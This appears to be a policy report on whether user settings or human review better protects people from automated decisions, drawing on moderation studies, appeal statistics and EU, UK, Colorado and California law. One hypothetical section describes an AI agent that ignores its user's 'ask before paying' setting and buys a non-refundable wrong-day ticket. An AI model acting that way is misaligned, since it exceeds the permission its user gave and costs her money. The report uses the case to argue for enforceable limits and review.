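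Most interviewees didn't think settings relieve platforms of responsibility. They wanted the platform to remove the worst posts by default, partly because children and people who struggle with technology may be unable to set up a filter. They also wanted controls of their own.

### Whether settings work

Interviewees kept switching between the settings and the simulated feed to check whether a change had done what they wanted. They could do this because the feed always held 30 posts and updated immediately. On a real platform, the posts change even when the settings don't. If a user moves a slider and sees less abuse an hour later, the slider may have worked, or people may just have been posting less abuse. To find out, the user would need a second account that differed only in that setting.

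The sliders were hard to interpret even in the simulation. By default, the feed contained 10 harmless posts and 20 toxic ones, with five toxic posts in each of four grades. One slider worked by intensity and hid the worst grade first. The other worked by proportion and hid five toxic posts at random with each step. The table shows the result of moving each slider two steps.

| | Intensity slider | Proportion slider |
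|---|---|---|
| Toxic posts hidden | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Posts of the worst grade still showing, on average | 0 of 5 | 2.5 of 5 |
| Chance that at least one of them still shows | 0% | 98% |

Both sliders hide half of the toxic posts, but only the intensity slider suits someone who dreads the worst ones, and users can't tell that from a label such as "some moderation". One interviewee saw so little difference between neighbouring levels of a five-level slider that he thought three levels would be enough. Jhaver and colleagues acknowledge that the design of their simulation may partly explain such reactions.

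Interviewees also wondered what counted as "toxic" or "name-calling". Examples of the posts that each level would hide made the levels clearer, though one woman objected that she would then have to read what she was trying to avoid. More levels don't necessarily give people more control. Similarly, the research on recommendation systems that Jhaver and colleagues review found that users often appreciate having controls, but too many make a system confusing and tiring to use.

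Asking users whether they like a setting can't show a platform that the setting works. Participants in Dietvorst and colleagues' study embraced a model that they could change by only 2 percentiles, and people might be just as pleased with a slider that barely affects their feed. In the interview with Massey, Simmons predicts that people would be more willing to ride in a self-driving car if there were a difficult, unusual way to take over, even if nobody ever needed it. He may well be right, and such a control could still be valuable in an emergency. But a company that mainly wants people to accept its software has a reason to offer only as much control as it takes to keep them content.

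Many settings depend on users trusting the platform. *Personal Moderation Configurations on Facebook* (Jhaver, 2024) asked 1,061 American Facebook users how they would set a hypothetical control for posts they might find upsetting or offensive. About 34 percent would allow such posts, 39 percent would limit them and 27 percent would limit them even more. People who trusted Facebook's moderation tended to choose stricter settings. This is only a correlation, but it isn't surprising, because users decide how much to hide while Facebook decides which posts are offensive.

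Choosing a level in a survey also takes none of the effort that the interviewees complained about, so fewer than the 66 percent who said they would limit such posts may actually find the control and use it. Muting a friend who often posts offensive things was less popular, with about 48 percent saying they were likely to do it and 30 percent saying they were unlikely to. Muting requires less trust in Facebook's judgment, because the user picks the account, but it also hides the friend's other posts. People with a greater fear of missing out were less willing to mute, although they didn't choose noticeably looser settings.

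Some of the people Jhaver and colleagues interviewed distrusted platforms enough to look for third-party filters, and they thought more highly of tools from universities and non-profit companies.

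## When people turn to settings and when they turn to a person

No known study has let the same people choose between a setting and a human review, so any account of when each serves them better is an inference.

The closest evidence is the Collective Intelligence Project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)*, which reports a survey of more than a thousand people about AI agents. About eight in ten preferred agents that ask before acting in high-stakes matters, such as handling money or suggesting medical treatment, even if asking makes them slower. A user could turn on this behavior as a setting. Among people who use AI at work every day, 94 percent also wanted a person to step in when it makes an error. If these daily users answered the first question like everyone else, at least 74 percent of them wanted both.

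But respondents didn't have to choose between a setting and a person, so the survey can't show whether a good setting makes a person less necessary. The Collective Intelligence Project also describes a later round of the same series as a structured dialogue, not a nationally representative poll, and that caution presumably applies to this round too.

### Knowing that there is someone to ask

To ask for a human review, people have to know they can, and it helps to know that software made the decision. The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), published a survey of 1,480 residents in April 2026. According to the trade news site PPC Land, 37 percent did not know they had a right to human intervention when software makes an important decision about them. More people, 81 percent, knew they could have their data corrected or deleted.

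Real awareness of the right to a human may be even lower. The researchers included an invented right in the list, the right "not to be treated by a computer", and 37 percent believed they had it, so some of the people who recognised the real right may also have been guessing. But someone who had vaguely heard of the real right could easily have mistaken the invented one for it. Only 15 percent of the people invited completed the survey, and they probably take more interest in the subject than most.

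The survey also described everyday situations and asked how likely it was that an algorithm using personal data lay behind them. Eighty-seven percent of respondents thought an algorithm was probably responsible when someone shops for party supplies and then sees advertisements for them everywhere, compared with 39 percent when several large companies reject the same job applicant and 36 percent when a housing applicant is never invited to a viewing. So people were much more likely to suspect an algorithm in the case where a setting would be the natural remedy than in the cases where they might want a review. Their doubts about the job applicant's case may have been right, since many employers still reject applicants manually.

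Sometimes a person has almost no way of knowing how a decision about them was made. In October 2026 the Dutch data protection authority (AP) warned that debt collectors in the Netherlands use AI and information from social media to estimate whether people can pay, and that software appears to make some of the decisions on its own. Metro's *Privacywaakhond waarschuwt* (2026) reports that the AP had examined 29 agencies. If an agency has matched a debtor to the wrong social media account, she can't correct the match or ask anyone to review it until she learns that the agency used posts from that account.

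### How often people appeal, and how often they win

In the Dutch survey, 19 percent of respondents had experienced an adverse decision that the organisation could not explain. Of these, 44 percent complained to the organisation and 39 percent complained to nobody. Among those who complained to nobody, 31 percent hadn't known they could complain, 27 percent hadn't known where or how, 20 percent thought the matter wasn't serious enough, and 18 percent saw no point. The percentages for these reasons are based on only about 110 people. PPC Land at one point calls the decisions automated, but according to its own description, the survey question asked only about decisions without an explanation.

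Online platforms receive far more appeals. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that users in the European Union appealed 165 million decisions about their content or accounts through the platforms' own complaint systems, and that platforms reversed 30 percent of them.

A rough appeal rate for the second half of 2025 can be calculated from two sources, which the table combines. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) lists how many actions platforms reported taking on their own initiative to enforce their rules. *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, a tally by Maynard on a personal website, gives the number of complaints. YouTube's actions include those against advertisements.

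| Platform | Actions | Complaints | Complaints per 100 actions | Complaints that succeeded, at least in part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 258.7 million | 15.4 million | 6.0 | 46.2% |
| YouTube | 78.2 million | 7.0 million | 9.0 | 9.6% |
| Snapchat | 19.8 million | 0.13 million | 0.7 | 11.8% |

Most actions evidently go unchallenged, but the complaint rates are uncertain. Some complaints are about other kinds of actions or actions from an earlier period. If few of YouTube's complaints came from advertisers, its rate for everyone else could be as high as 23 per 100. Trujillo and colleagues found that the platforms' reports often disagree with the public database where platforms have to log each action. TikTok logged only 169.2 million actions there, and using that figure would raise its rate to about 9 per 100. Excluding advertisements, YouTube reported almost 30 million actions but logged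 about 170,000 in the database.

The last column is not a good estimate of the share of decisions that were wrong, because people with a good case are more likely to complain. Dutch parking fines show how large the difference can be. Many Dutch cities use scan cars, which photograph number plates and automatically check whether the driver has paid. Blik op Nieuws' *AP*, a news report on a study by the regulator, puts the share of wrongful fines at more than 10 percent, yet between 40 and 62 percent of objections succeed.

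A low success rate is just as ambiguous. YouTube may make better initial decisions than TikTok, its reviewers may be more reluctant to change them, or it may receive more hopeless complaints. YouTube does treat many complaints as unfounded. Maynard attributes to it 1.5 million of the about 1.65 million suspensions that platforms imposed on people for "manifestly unfounded complaints", so an appeal can carry a risk even when it is free.

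Users who lose can take the dispute to an independent body, but hardly any do. Maynard counts 14,989 such disputes in the half-year, about one for every 1,800 complaints that the platforms rejected. The independent bodies found against the platform in 85.5 percent of the disputes they decided. The European Commission gives a figure of 52 percent for the previous half-year. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (2026) cautions that these caseloads are small and that the people who bring disputes select themselves, so readers can infer little from either figure about the millions who gave up after the first refusal.

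None of these numbers covers settings. A count of how many people change their feed or privacy settings would be useful, but it wouldn't show whether the others like the default or never found the menu. It also wouldn't be fair to compare that count with the number of appeals. If Ines mutes ten topics in her news feed and appeals once against the removal of her joke, she hasn't shown that she prefers settings ten to one, because muting a topic would not have brought the joke back.

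### Five conditions that may favour a setting

A better comparison starts from what each remedy can do. Five conditions seem to make a setting more useful:

1. The decision recurs, so there are later decisions for the setting to change.
2. The choice is the user's own to make.
3. The stakes are low, so a mistake does little harm before she changes the setting.
4. The result doesn't affect other people.
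5. She knows what to change.

The table shows how they apply to Ines's three decisions and to a fourth, in which her AI agent buys something without the required permission.

| Condition | Refused loan | Removed post | Ranked feed | Agent that overstepped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurs | Rarely | Sometimes | Constantly | Often |
| Her own choice | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Low stakes | No | Usually | Usually | Sometimes |
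| Others unaffected | No | No | Mostly | Mostly |
| Knows what to change | Rarely | Sometimes | Roughly | Usually |

The agent and the post are more useful for working out which conditions matter, because the loan meets almost none of them and the feed meets nearly all.

People also want settings when the stakes are high. Respondents to the Collective Intelligence Project wanted agents to ask first in the matters where a mistake would hurt most. High stakes seem to make both settings and human review more valuable, because people want to prevent a serious mistake and have someone to turn to if it happens anyway. When little is at stake, a review may not be worth the trouble, as some of the Dutch respondents who never complained evidently felt.

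The fourth condition is largely a special case of the second. If a choice harms other people, it isn't entirely the user's own, and Jhaver and Zhang found that people who thought offensive posts had a strong influence on others were less likely to prefer a personal filter. Ines's removed joke is such a case. The platform took it for a threat, and if authors could exempt their own posts from the rule against threats, people who make threats would use that setting.

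A setting is of some use even for removed posts, because the software will check a person's later posts too. For instance, a platform could let Ines choose to be warned before she publishes anything its software would remove. She could then reword her next joke, but the first one would stay down until somebody reviewed it.

Of these conditions, better design can do most about knowing what to change. Ines can tell that her feed contains too much politics, but she may not know that this is because she lingers over posts that annoy her. A button marked "less of this" would let her act on what she does know. Design changes like this wouldn't help with the loan, because the bank can't let applicants decide their own applications.

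So whose choice it is seems to matter most, and that can differ between two people affected by the same software. The order of posts is a matter of taste for a reader, but a musician who finds her audience through the feed may lose income if her posts appear lower, and the readers' settings don't help her. If the platform has deliberately hidden her posts from most people without telling her (a "shadow ban"), she needs someone to reconsider that decision. The European Commission includes shadow bans among the decisions that users can challenge.

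Even a reader may need a person if the control doesn't work. Suppose Ines mutes politics and still sees it every morning. She would want to reach someone who could find out why, which is closer to reporting a fault than to appealing a decision.

### When the data are wrong

If the bank refused Ines's loan because it recorded her income wrongly, data correction would help her more than a reviewer who trusts the record, even though a refused loan looks like the clearest case for human review. In the Consumer Reports survey, 91 percent of people said they would want data correction if an AI had used wrong information about them.

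Correcting a mistake is especially valuable when it affects many decisions. PPC Land describes a case that the AP documented, in which software that allocates social housing excluded a man named Jason from viewings because it miscalculated his income. He found out only after asking to see his data. An employee who reviewed one missed viewing might have got him into that one, but correcting his income would help with every later one. If the fault was in the formula rather than his file, someone would have to fix the software to stop it from excluding other people too.

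The case also shows the weakness of data correction. Most Dutch respondents knew they could have wrong data corrected, but only about a third suspected that an algorithm was involved in the scenario based on Jason's experience. People who blame bad luck or a long waiting list have no reason to request their files.

Some people need both a correction and a person to review their case. A Dutch driver with a disability usually displays her parking permit behind the windscreen, where the scan car can't detect it. Municipalities don't link these permits to number plates by default, so she gets an automatic fine if she hasn't paid for parking. If she objects and wins, she gets that money back, but the car will come past again next week and still have no record of her permit. Linking the permit to her plate would prevent the next fine, but it wouldn't cancel the ones she already has. She may have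 several, because a fine can take days to reach her and she may park in the same place before then.

A permanent entry linked to her number plate would not help a driver fined while unloading a van, since she is presumably not always unloading. Unloading can exempt her from the fine, but the scan car takes only a snapshot, which doesn't show what she was doing. She needs a person to consider her explanation. According to Blik op Nieuws, however, objection procedures are slow and often automated too, so her objection may not reach a person.

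### An agent that ignored its instructions

Suppose Ines asks an AI agent to find her a flight and turns on the setting that makes it ask before paying. The agent finds a cheap ticket and buys it without asking. The ticket is for the wrong day, and the airline doesn't give refunds.

This decision meets most of the conditions for a setting, but Ines had already used one, and turning it on again would achieve nothing. A limit that the agent cannot get past might help, such as a payment card that rejects anything above $50 until she approves it. The two controls look much alike to her, but only the setting depends on the agent following an instruction.

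People's willingness to use agents seems to depend on the controls they have. Stanford FSI's *People Shaping AI* describes a forum in November 2025 at which 503 people from the United States and India discussed agents in small groups and questioned experts. They were wary of agents in medicine and finance, but more open to them with safeguards such as requiring the user's approval before the agent completes an action. They also preferred agents to ask about their cultural norms instead of guessing. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) adds that they would rather provide this information themselves than have the agent infer it from their location or language. Meta and several other companies with an interest in agents helped organise the forum, although outside academics and non-profit groups checked the briefing materials.

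If Ines's agent interrupts her twenty times a day, she may start approving requests without reading them. A sensible setting might let the agent reorder coffee on its own but make it ask before booking flights.

None of this gets Ines her money back. Three-quarters of the Collective Intelligence Project's respondents thought it very important that people get automatic refunds when an AI makes a financial mistake. For a clear mistake, an automatic refund could be better than either a setting or a review, because Ines wouldn't have to persuade anyone or wait for a reply.

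She would need a person if the company disputed the mistake. It might argue that she had asked for the cheapest ticket and got it. The setting is supposed to make reviews less necessary, but even though it failed, it might make a review more useful to her, because the reviewer could check a record that she had told the agent to ask first. Without that record, the argument would be about what she meant.

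### An experiment with both options

An experiment could measure which of these effects is stronger. Give each participant a shopping agent and a budget for ten small purchases, and let her keep whatever money is left. The agent sometimes buys the wrong thing, which costs her real money. The researchers then vary four things at random:

- whether she has a setting that makes the agent ask before it pays
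- whether the setting takes one minute or ten to set up
- whether she can ask a person to review a purchase and refund it
- how much money or waiting time a review costs

Researchers can also change how hard it is to get a review in settings outside a laboratory. *AppealMod* (2023) reports an experiment on r/pics, a Reddit forum. When banned users appealed, software randomly assigned them to one of two groups, and one group had to complete a form before the human moderators saw their appeals.

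The researchers could measure what a review is worth to each participant by asking her, before the shopping starts, the most she would pay to have one available. A computer then draws a price at random. If that price is no higher than her answer, she pays it and gets the option of a review. Otherwise she pays nothing and doesn't get the option. Her answer affects whether she buys but not what she pays, so she has no reason to overstate or understate it.

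If $V_0$ is the average answer among people without the setting and $V_1$ the average among people who have it, the result that matters is

$$\Delta V = V_1 - V_0$$

A negative $\Delta V$ means that the setting and review are substitutes, because people who have one want the other less. A positive $\Delta V$ means that they are complements, and each makes the other more useful. Economists usually test for this by changing a price, but here the time it takes to set up the setting can be changed instead. When setup takes longer, say ten minutes, more people should ask for reviews if the two are substitutes, and fewer if they are complements.

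All the numbers in this table are invented. The last two columns show the share of people who ask for at least one review when both options are available and the price of a review stays the same.

| Invented result | Value of review without the setting | Value with the setting | Ask for review, one-minute setting | Ask for review, ten-minute setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substitutes | $2.00 | $0.80 | 15% | 25% |
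| Unrelated | $2.00 | $2.00 | 20% | 20% |
| Complements | $2.00 | $2.70 | 25% | 15% |

In the first row, the setting removes 60 percent of the value of a review, and people who don't bother to use the setting rely on the reviewer instead. In the third row, people with the setting value a review more, perhaps because they can prove what they told the agent to do. With 500 people in each group and answers that typically differ from the average by $1.50, the margin of error for $\Delta V$ would be about 19 cents, small enough to tell the three rows apart.

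People might value a review less when a setting makes the agent ask before buying, because the agent then makes fewer bad purchases for a reviewer to correct. If the setting halved the number of mistakes and people wanted reviews only to correct them, the value of a review should fall from $2.00 to about $1.00. But job seekers in Wang and colleagues' experiment valued a review about equally whatever the system's error rate. If shoppers are like them, the value should fall by much less.

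The researchers could also test a setting that gives people control without preventing mistakes, such as one that lets them choose which of several equally unreliable shops the agent tries first. If people valued a review less when they had this setting, control itself would be replacing some of what they want from a reviewer.

A more serious problem is that the value of a review may depend on when participants are asked. Before anything goes wrong, a participant with a good setting may think a review is hardly worth paying for. After the agent has wasted $10 of her money, the setting can't undo the purchase, and a review may be worth as much to her as to someone who never had the setting. The researchers should therefore ask for a price at both points. A company that asked only at the start could conclude that its customers didn't need reviewers, even though the same customers might want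 one after a bad purchase.

The shopping agent is also a case where a setting should work well. To test the conditions, the researchers would have to change them one at a time. They could give some participants one purchase instead of ten, or have the agent's mistakes cost another participant money. In a version closer to the loan, software could grade a participant's short piece of writing and decide whether she gets a bonus. She could choose how the software presents its decisions, but not the standard it applies. If the second condition matters as much as it seems to, that setting should barely change how much she would pay to have a person read her work.

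## What rights to a human and rights to a setting the law gives

Whether Ines can insist on any of these options depends on where she lives, what the software decided and sometimes how large the company is. Laws generally let people ask for a human review of important decisions, reach an employee for customer service, and turn off personalised ranking on the largest platforms. Fewer laws let people refuse an automated decision before it is made, and those that do allow companies several exceptions.

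### Review under European and British law

The best-known provision is Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. It covers decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example, so Article 22 covers Ines's loan if no employee took part in the decision.

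An organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, the person has explicitly consented, or a law authorises it. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises the decision must contain safeguards, but these need not include human intervention. A benefits office that automates decisions under a statute might therefore have to offer people fewer safeguards than a bank does.

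Ines has to ask for the human intervention, and the bank normally has a month to respond. But in a 2023 judgment about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice treated the limits on when software may decide alone as a prohibition that applies whether or not anyone invokes it.

Article 22 doesn't define human intervention. Simply running the software again would clearly not be enough, but it is less clear whether it would be enough if an employee checked the data first.

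The word "solely" in Article 22 excludes many decisions. If a loan officer considers the software's recommendation and then refuses the loan, the article gives Ines no rights. An officer who approves whatever the software recommends doesn't count as human involvement, because European data protection authorities expect the human to have the authority and competence to change the result. The SCHUFA judgment closed another gap by holding that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. SCHUFA had argued that it only supplied the score and that the bank made the decision.

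A newer EU directive on consumer credit (2023/2225) omits the word "solely". Under its Article 18, a borrower can ask for human intervention whenever the assessment of her creditworthiness involves automated processing of her data, even if an employee also took part. The lender must then explain the assessment, hear her point of view and, if she asks, review the decision. National laws under the directive were due to apply from 20 November 2026. The directive is closer than Article 22 to what people in the loan experiment asked for, since many wanted applicants to be able to discuss a refusal with someone.

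In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as a list of conditions under which organisations may let software decide alone. A decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. Organisations could automate more decisions, but people would keep the right to human intervention. This proposal is separate from the Digital Omnibus on AI, which became law in July 2026. Article 22 keeps its current wording unless the European Parliament and the Council agree to change it.

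Britain has already gone further with the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which replaced Article 22 in British law with Articles 22A to 22D, in force since February 2026. Organisations can now let software make most significant decisions alone, provided they tell the person about the decision and let them contest it, make representations and obtain human intervention. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data such as health records. The act treats a decision as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement", and ministers can make regulations on what that means.

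A British bank therefore no longer needs one of three permitted grounds before using software to refuse Ines. Her protection now depends mostly on her asking for a human. More than a third of people in the Dutch survey didn't know they could do this under the EU's version of the law.

### Colorado's second attempt

Colorado has come closest to a general right of review in the United States. It first passed a law with a right of appeal in 2024. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) reports that the state repealed that law in May 2026, weeks before it was due to take effect.

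The replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers decisions about education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential government services, according to the official summary, the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). A company must tell people when it uses automated decision-making software. If the decision goes against someone, the company has 30 days to describe the software's role in plain language. That person can then ask for the data used in the decision, have factual errors corrected, and request "meaningful human review and reconsideration".

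This right covers more decisions than Article 22 because the software need only have "materially influenced" the decision. The National Law Review's *Colorado’s AI Rules Come Into Focus* (2026) reports that under an October draft of the state's rules, if a manager sees a tool's score and makes a decision that matches it, the draft presumes that the tool influenced her. This applies even if she also interviewed every candidate and read their files, though the employer can try to prove otherwise.

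So a rejected applicant in Denver could ask for a human review even if a human had made the decision, while one in Dublin usually couldn't. The job seekers in Wang and colleagues' experiment would see some point in asking, since they valued a review no less when a human had made the decision.

The bill also addressed the worry about token humans. The version that lawmakers introduced, Colorado General Assembly's *Concerning the Use of Automated Decision-Making Technology in Consequential Decisions* (2026), required a reviewer who:

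- has the authority to change the decision
- has training for the task
- considers the relevant primary evidence that is available
- doesn't default to the software's output

In the opinion piece *Every customer should have the right to reach a human*, consumer columnist Elliott (2026) similarly describes the enacted right as review by a trained person who can overturn the decision. But the definition in the introduced bill didn't require the reviewer to speak to the applicant, so someone who mainly wants a hearing may be disappointed.

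A company has to provide the review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The state's Department of Law adopted rules on this on 19 November 2026. According to the National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026), the factors include the potential harm to the person, the cost of a review, technical feasibility and the availability of qualified staff. A company that declines a review has to support its decision with specific evidence.

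Ines's bank would probably struggle to justify refusing her a review, because a refused loan can do a lot of harm and one review costs little. An employer that rejected 40,000 applicants for a few jobs could make a better case. The staffing factor is a little worrying, since a company decides how many reviewers to train.

The introduced bill also limited the right to correct data, which didn't extend to opinions, predictions or scores. Ines could have the bank correct its record of her income, but if she thought the resulting score was unfair, she would need the review. The October draft would also have required companies, where possible, to suspend the adverse outcome while they corrected the data. That could matter a great deal to a job applicant, who might otherwise lose the job to someone else before the correction was made.

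Some people with good reason to want a review have no legal right to one. The introduced bill excluded content moderation and product recommendations, so it would not have covered Ines's removed joke or, probably, her news feed. Mondaq's *Colorado’s Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026) reports that, according to the Department of Law, the act also doesn't apply to state and local governments, although its list of covered decisions includes public benefits. A law like this would not have helped the people Michigan's unemployment agency wrongly accused of fraud, or the Houston teachers, who worked for a public school district.

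It is also unclear when anyone will be able to enforce the act. Only Colorado's attorney general can do so, and until 2030 he must usually first give a company 60 days to fix a violation. The act gives individuals no new right to sue. Elon Musk's company xAI has challenged the act in federal court. According to Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026), xAI has 28 days after the state adopts its rules, until about 17 December, to ask the court to block the act. The attorney general can't enforce it until 14 days after the court rules on that request. So in January, Ines might have a right to review, but no one could enforce it against a bank yet.

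### Complaints about removed posts

Ines would have more legal protection for her joke in Europe. The EU's Digital Services Act has applied to the largest online platforms since August 2023 and to others since February 2024. It allows software to remove her post with no human involved, but the platform has to tell her if that happened. Article 20 then gives her at least six months to complain for free. People who reported a post that the platform left up can complain too. The smallest companies are exempt.

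The platform may use software to handle the complaint, but it can't rely on software alone, and "appropriately qualified staff" must supervise the decision. This doesn't quite guarantee that an employee will read the joke and think about it. The article doesn't specify how much attention each complaint must get, and TikTok received about 84,000 a day in the second half of 2025.

Article 20 also applies to decisions without serious effects, so Ines doesn't have to show that losing a joke harmed her. She would have to show that under Article 22 of the GDPR, and would probably fail.

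### A person to talk to

Rights to review don't help someone who has a problem but no decision to challenge. Elliott gives the example of Amy Pollick, who lost $125 when hackers emptied her PayPal account. An automated assistant offered four times to connect her to a human, and she accepted each time, but it never connected her. Laws about "consequential" decisions didn't apply because nobody had refused her credit, housing or a job.

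California's governor signed Assembly Bill 1609 on 28 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January, according to Komando's *Companies are finally bringing humans back* (2026). The law covers businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue and forbids them to pass off a chatbot as a human (GovBuddy, *AB 1609*, 2026). When a customer asks for a person during business hours, the business must make a good-faith effort to connect her within 15 minutes or give her an appointment within one business day. It should also try to keep each later hold under 15 minutes and the total wait under an hour.

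Lawmakers weakened the bill. CalMatters' *AB 1609* (2026) shows that an early version required a human within five minutes and a complaint process for customers who couldn't reach one. A survey quoted in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Customer service chatbots* (2026) suggests that this shorter limit would have suited customers better. Of 594 consumers, 81 percent would rather wait at least a minute for a person than use an AI assistant immediately, but only 28 percent of that group, or about 23 percent of all respondents, would wait more than five minutes.

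The law also leaves out services that offer a free option. This addresses part of the objection from InternetWorks, which opposed the bill, that it treated a free app like a paid subscription. It also means that Ines probably can't use the law to reach someone at her social network. Hospitals are exempt for most purposes, and so are the credit reporting agencies whose files contribute to many loan refusals.

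Even where AB 1609 applies, it gives a customer only the right to talk to a person. It defines a customer service agent as any natural person who provides service or support, and it doesn't require the agent to have the power to change a decision. A customer who can't reach an agent can't sue. Only public prosecutors can seek penalties, of up to $5,000 for the first violation and $10,000 for each later one. A business meets the law's good-faith standard if it uses commercially reasonable methods designed to comply.

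California already has a narrower law for food-delivery platforms. Customer Experience Dive reports that the platforms must promptly connect customers with a human if automation can't solve the problem. CBS News describes the law more simply as an option to speak to a person on request. Under the first description, a customer reaches a human only after the chatbot has failed to help.

There is no comparable federal rule. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau planned to write one in 2024 that would have let customers reach a person by pressing a single button, but according to Elliott it never did.

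Some European rules are stricter. Spain's customer service law of December 2025, which gave larger companies a year to adapt, lets customers ask for a person and sets a target of answering most calls within three minutes. EU rules on financial services sold at a distance, due to apply from June 2026, let consumers using an online tool such as a chatbot ask for a human before they sign a contract. Both could get Ines a person to explain a loan, but neither gives her the right to have that person decide on it.

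### New York's request that an employer can refuse

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires bias audits of certain hiring tools and notice to candidates, as Wang and colleagues note. An employer must give the notice at least ten business days before using the tool on a candidate who lives in the city. The law at first seems to give candidates a right to a human option, because the notice must include instructions for requesting an alternative selection process or an accommodation.

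However, the city's rules add that employers don't have to provide an alternative process, so an employer can refuse an applicant's request for a human even if she follows the instructions. Another law may help her, for example if she needs an accommodation for a disability. Otherwise, she mainly gains the warning, which gives her time to decide whether to apply.

### Opting out in California

California's new privacy regulations seem to go further. From 1 January 2027, people can opt out when a business uses automated decision-making technology for significant decisions in areas such as lending, housing, education, employment and health care. Ines could use the opt-out like a setting, without giving a reason, but the result is closer to a human option because the business then has to decide about her in some other way. If she opts out after the software has started processing her data, the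 business has 15 business days to stop.

A business can avoid offering the opt-out by letting people appeal to a human instead. The reviewer must understand the software's output, consider any information the person submits and have the authority to overturn the decision. Elliott calls this "a loophole for companies, not a right for customers". That seems a bit harsh, since someone who wants a wrong decision corrected may well prefer the appeal. But the business chooses which to offer, and an appeal doesn't replace the opt-out for someone who doesn't want the software to assess her at all.

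In hiring, an employer may not have to offer either. The regulations contain a separate exception for software that an employer uses only to assess whether applicants can do the job, as long as the software works for that purpose and doesn't unlawfully discriminate.

The regulations also apply to fewer decisions than Colorado's act. They cover only software that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. If an employee knows how to interpret the output, considers it along with other information and can change the decision, the opt-out doesn't apply. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, points out that many systems may also fall outside the regulations because the underlying privacy law doesn't cover them. That law exempts personal data that banks handle under federal financial privacy rules, so Ines may not be able to opt out of the software that refused her loan.

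### Settings for a feed

The clearest legal right to a setting concerns the order of posts. Two articles of the Digital Services Act cover the systems that choose and rank them:

- Article 27 requires online platforms to explain the main factors behind their recommendations, and any options users have for changing them. If there are several options, users must be able to switch between them easily, from the part of the app where the ranked posts appear.
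- Article 38 requires at least one option that doesn't use profiling, meaning the automated use of personal data to assess things such as a person's interests or behaviour. It applies only to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

These rules don't give Ines quite what she wants, which is less politics in her feed. On a large platform she has the right to turn off profiling, and might then see the newest posts first, but that feed would still include all the politics posted by the accounts she follows. Article 27 doesn't require a platform to let users mute topics, so the company decides whether to offer that or other finer controls.

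Even a setting can be hard to use. In October 2025, in a case brought by the digital rights group Bits of Freedom, a court in Amsterdam ordered Meta to give Dutch users of Facebook and Instagram easier access to a feed without profiling, and to stop resetting their choice. Resets force users to make the same choice repeatedly, and those who don't notice may think they still have a protection they have lost.

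For advertising, an older rule gives people something much like a setting. Under Article 21 of the GDPR, anyone can object to the use of their data for direct marketing, including profiling for that purpose, and the company must stop.

### Oversight that nobody has to request

The EU's AI Act requires humans to oversee systems it classes as high-risk, including software that screens job applicants, assesses people's creditworthiness or decides who qualifies for public benefits. Article 14 requires the companies that build these systems to design them so that a person can understand their limits, disregard or override their output, and stop them. Article 26 requires the organisations that use them to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

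Neither article gives Ines a right she can invoke. Her bank owes these duties whether or not she knows about them, but she can't demand that the person who oversees the software look at her application. That person might satisfy Article 26 by watching for unusual patterns across thousands of decisions. This is human involvement rather than human review, though it could prevent mistakes that nobody would have appealed.

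American laws on health insurance contain similar duties, but these apply to each case. Elliott reports that California bars health plans from denying care solely on the basis of an algorithm, so a licensed human has to make the decision. A Georgia law that takes effect in 2027 requires a human to review and approve every adverse decision before the insurer sends it. Patients don't have to ask for a human, which helps those too ill to fill in forms.

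The AI Act lets people request an explanation. Under Article 86, a person can ask what role a high-risk system played in a decision about her and what the main elements of the decision were. This applies when an organisation used the system's output to make the decision, the effects on her are serious, and she believes it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The software need not have decided alone, so Article 86 covers some decisions that Article 22 of the GDPR does not. But it does not require anyone to reconsider the decision. If the explanation helped Ines find a wrong entry in her file, she would need another law to have it corrected.

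Most of this does not apply yet. The duties for high-risk uses such as hiring and lending were due to start in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027. For systems built into regulated products, they start on 2 August 2028. Article 86 was not postponed, but it depends on the act's classification of high-risk systems, so it will probably be of little use before December 2027.

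### Who can invoke what

The table leaves out the health insurance laws and Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act because they give the people they protect nothing to request.

| Law | Who can use it | What she can get | When she can use it | Against whom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 (since May 2018) | People whose data the GDPR protects | Human intervention, a hearing and a chance to contest | After a significant decision by software alone | The organisation that decided |
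| EU consumer credit directive, Article 18 (from 20 November 2026) | Consumers applying for credit | An explanation, a hearing and a review | After an assessment that involved automated processing | The lender |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A–22D (since February 2026) | People whose data British law protects | Human intervention, a hearing and a chance to contest | After a significant decision without meaningful human involvement | The organisation that decided |
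| Digital Services Act, Article 20 (fully since February 2024) | Users in the EU, including those who reported a post | A complaint that software alone may not decide | For at least six months after the decision | Online platforms, except the smallest |
| Colorado SB 26-189 (from 1 January 2027, enforcement restricted) | People seeking jobs, loans, housing and similar in Colorado | Data correction, and human review if commercially reasonable | After an adverse decision that software influenced | Companies, with exemptions, but not state or local government |
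| California AB 1609 (from 1 January 2027) | Customers with a California address | An employee to talk to | During business hours, with or without a decision | Businesses with revenue above $500 million, with exemptions |
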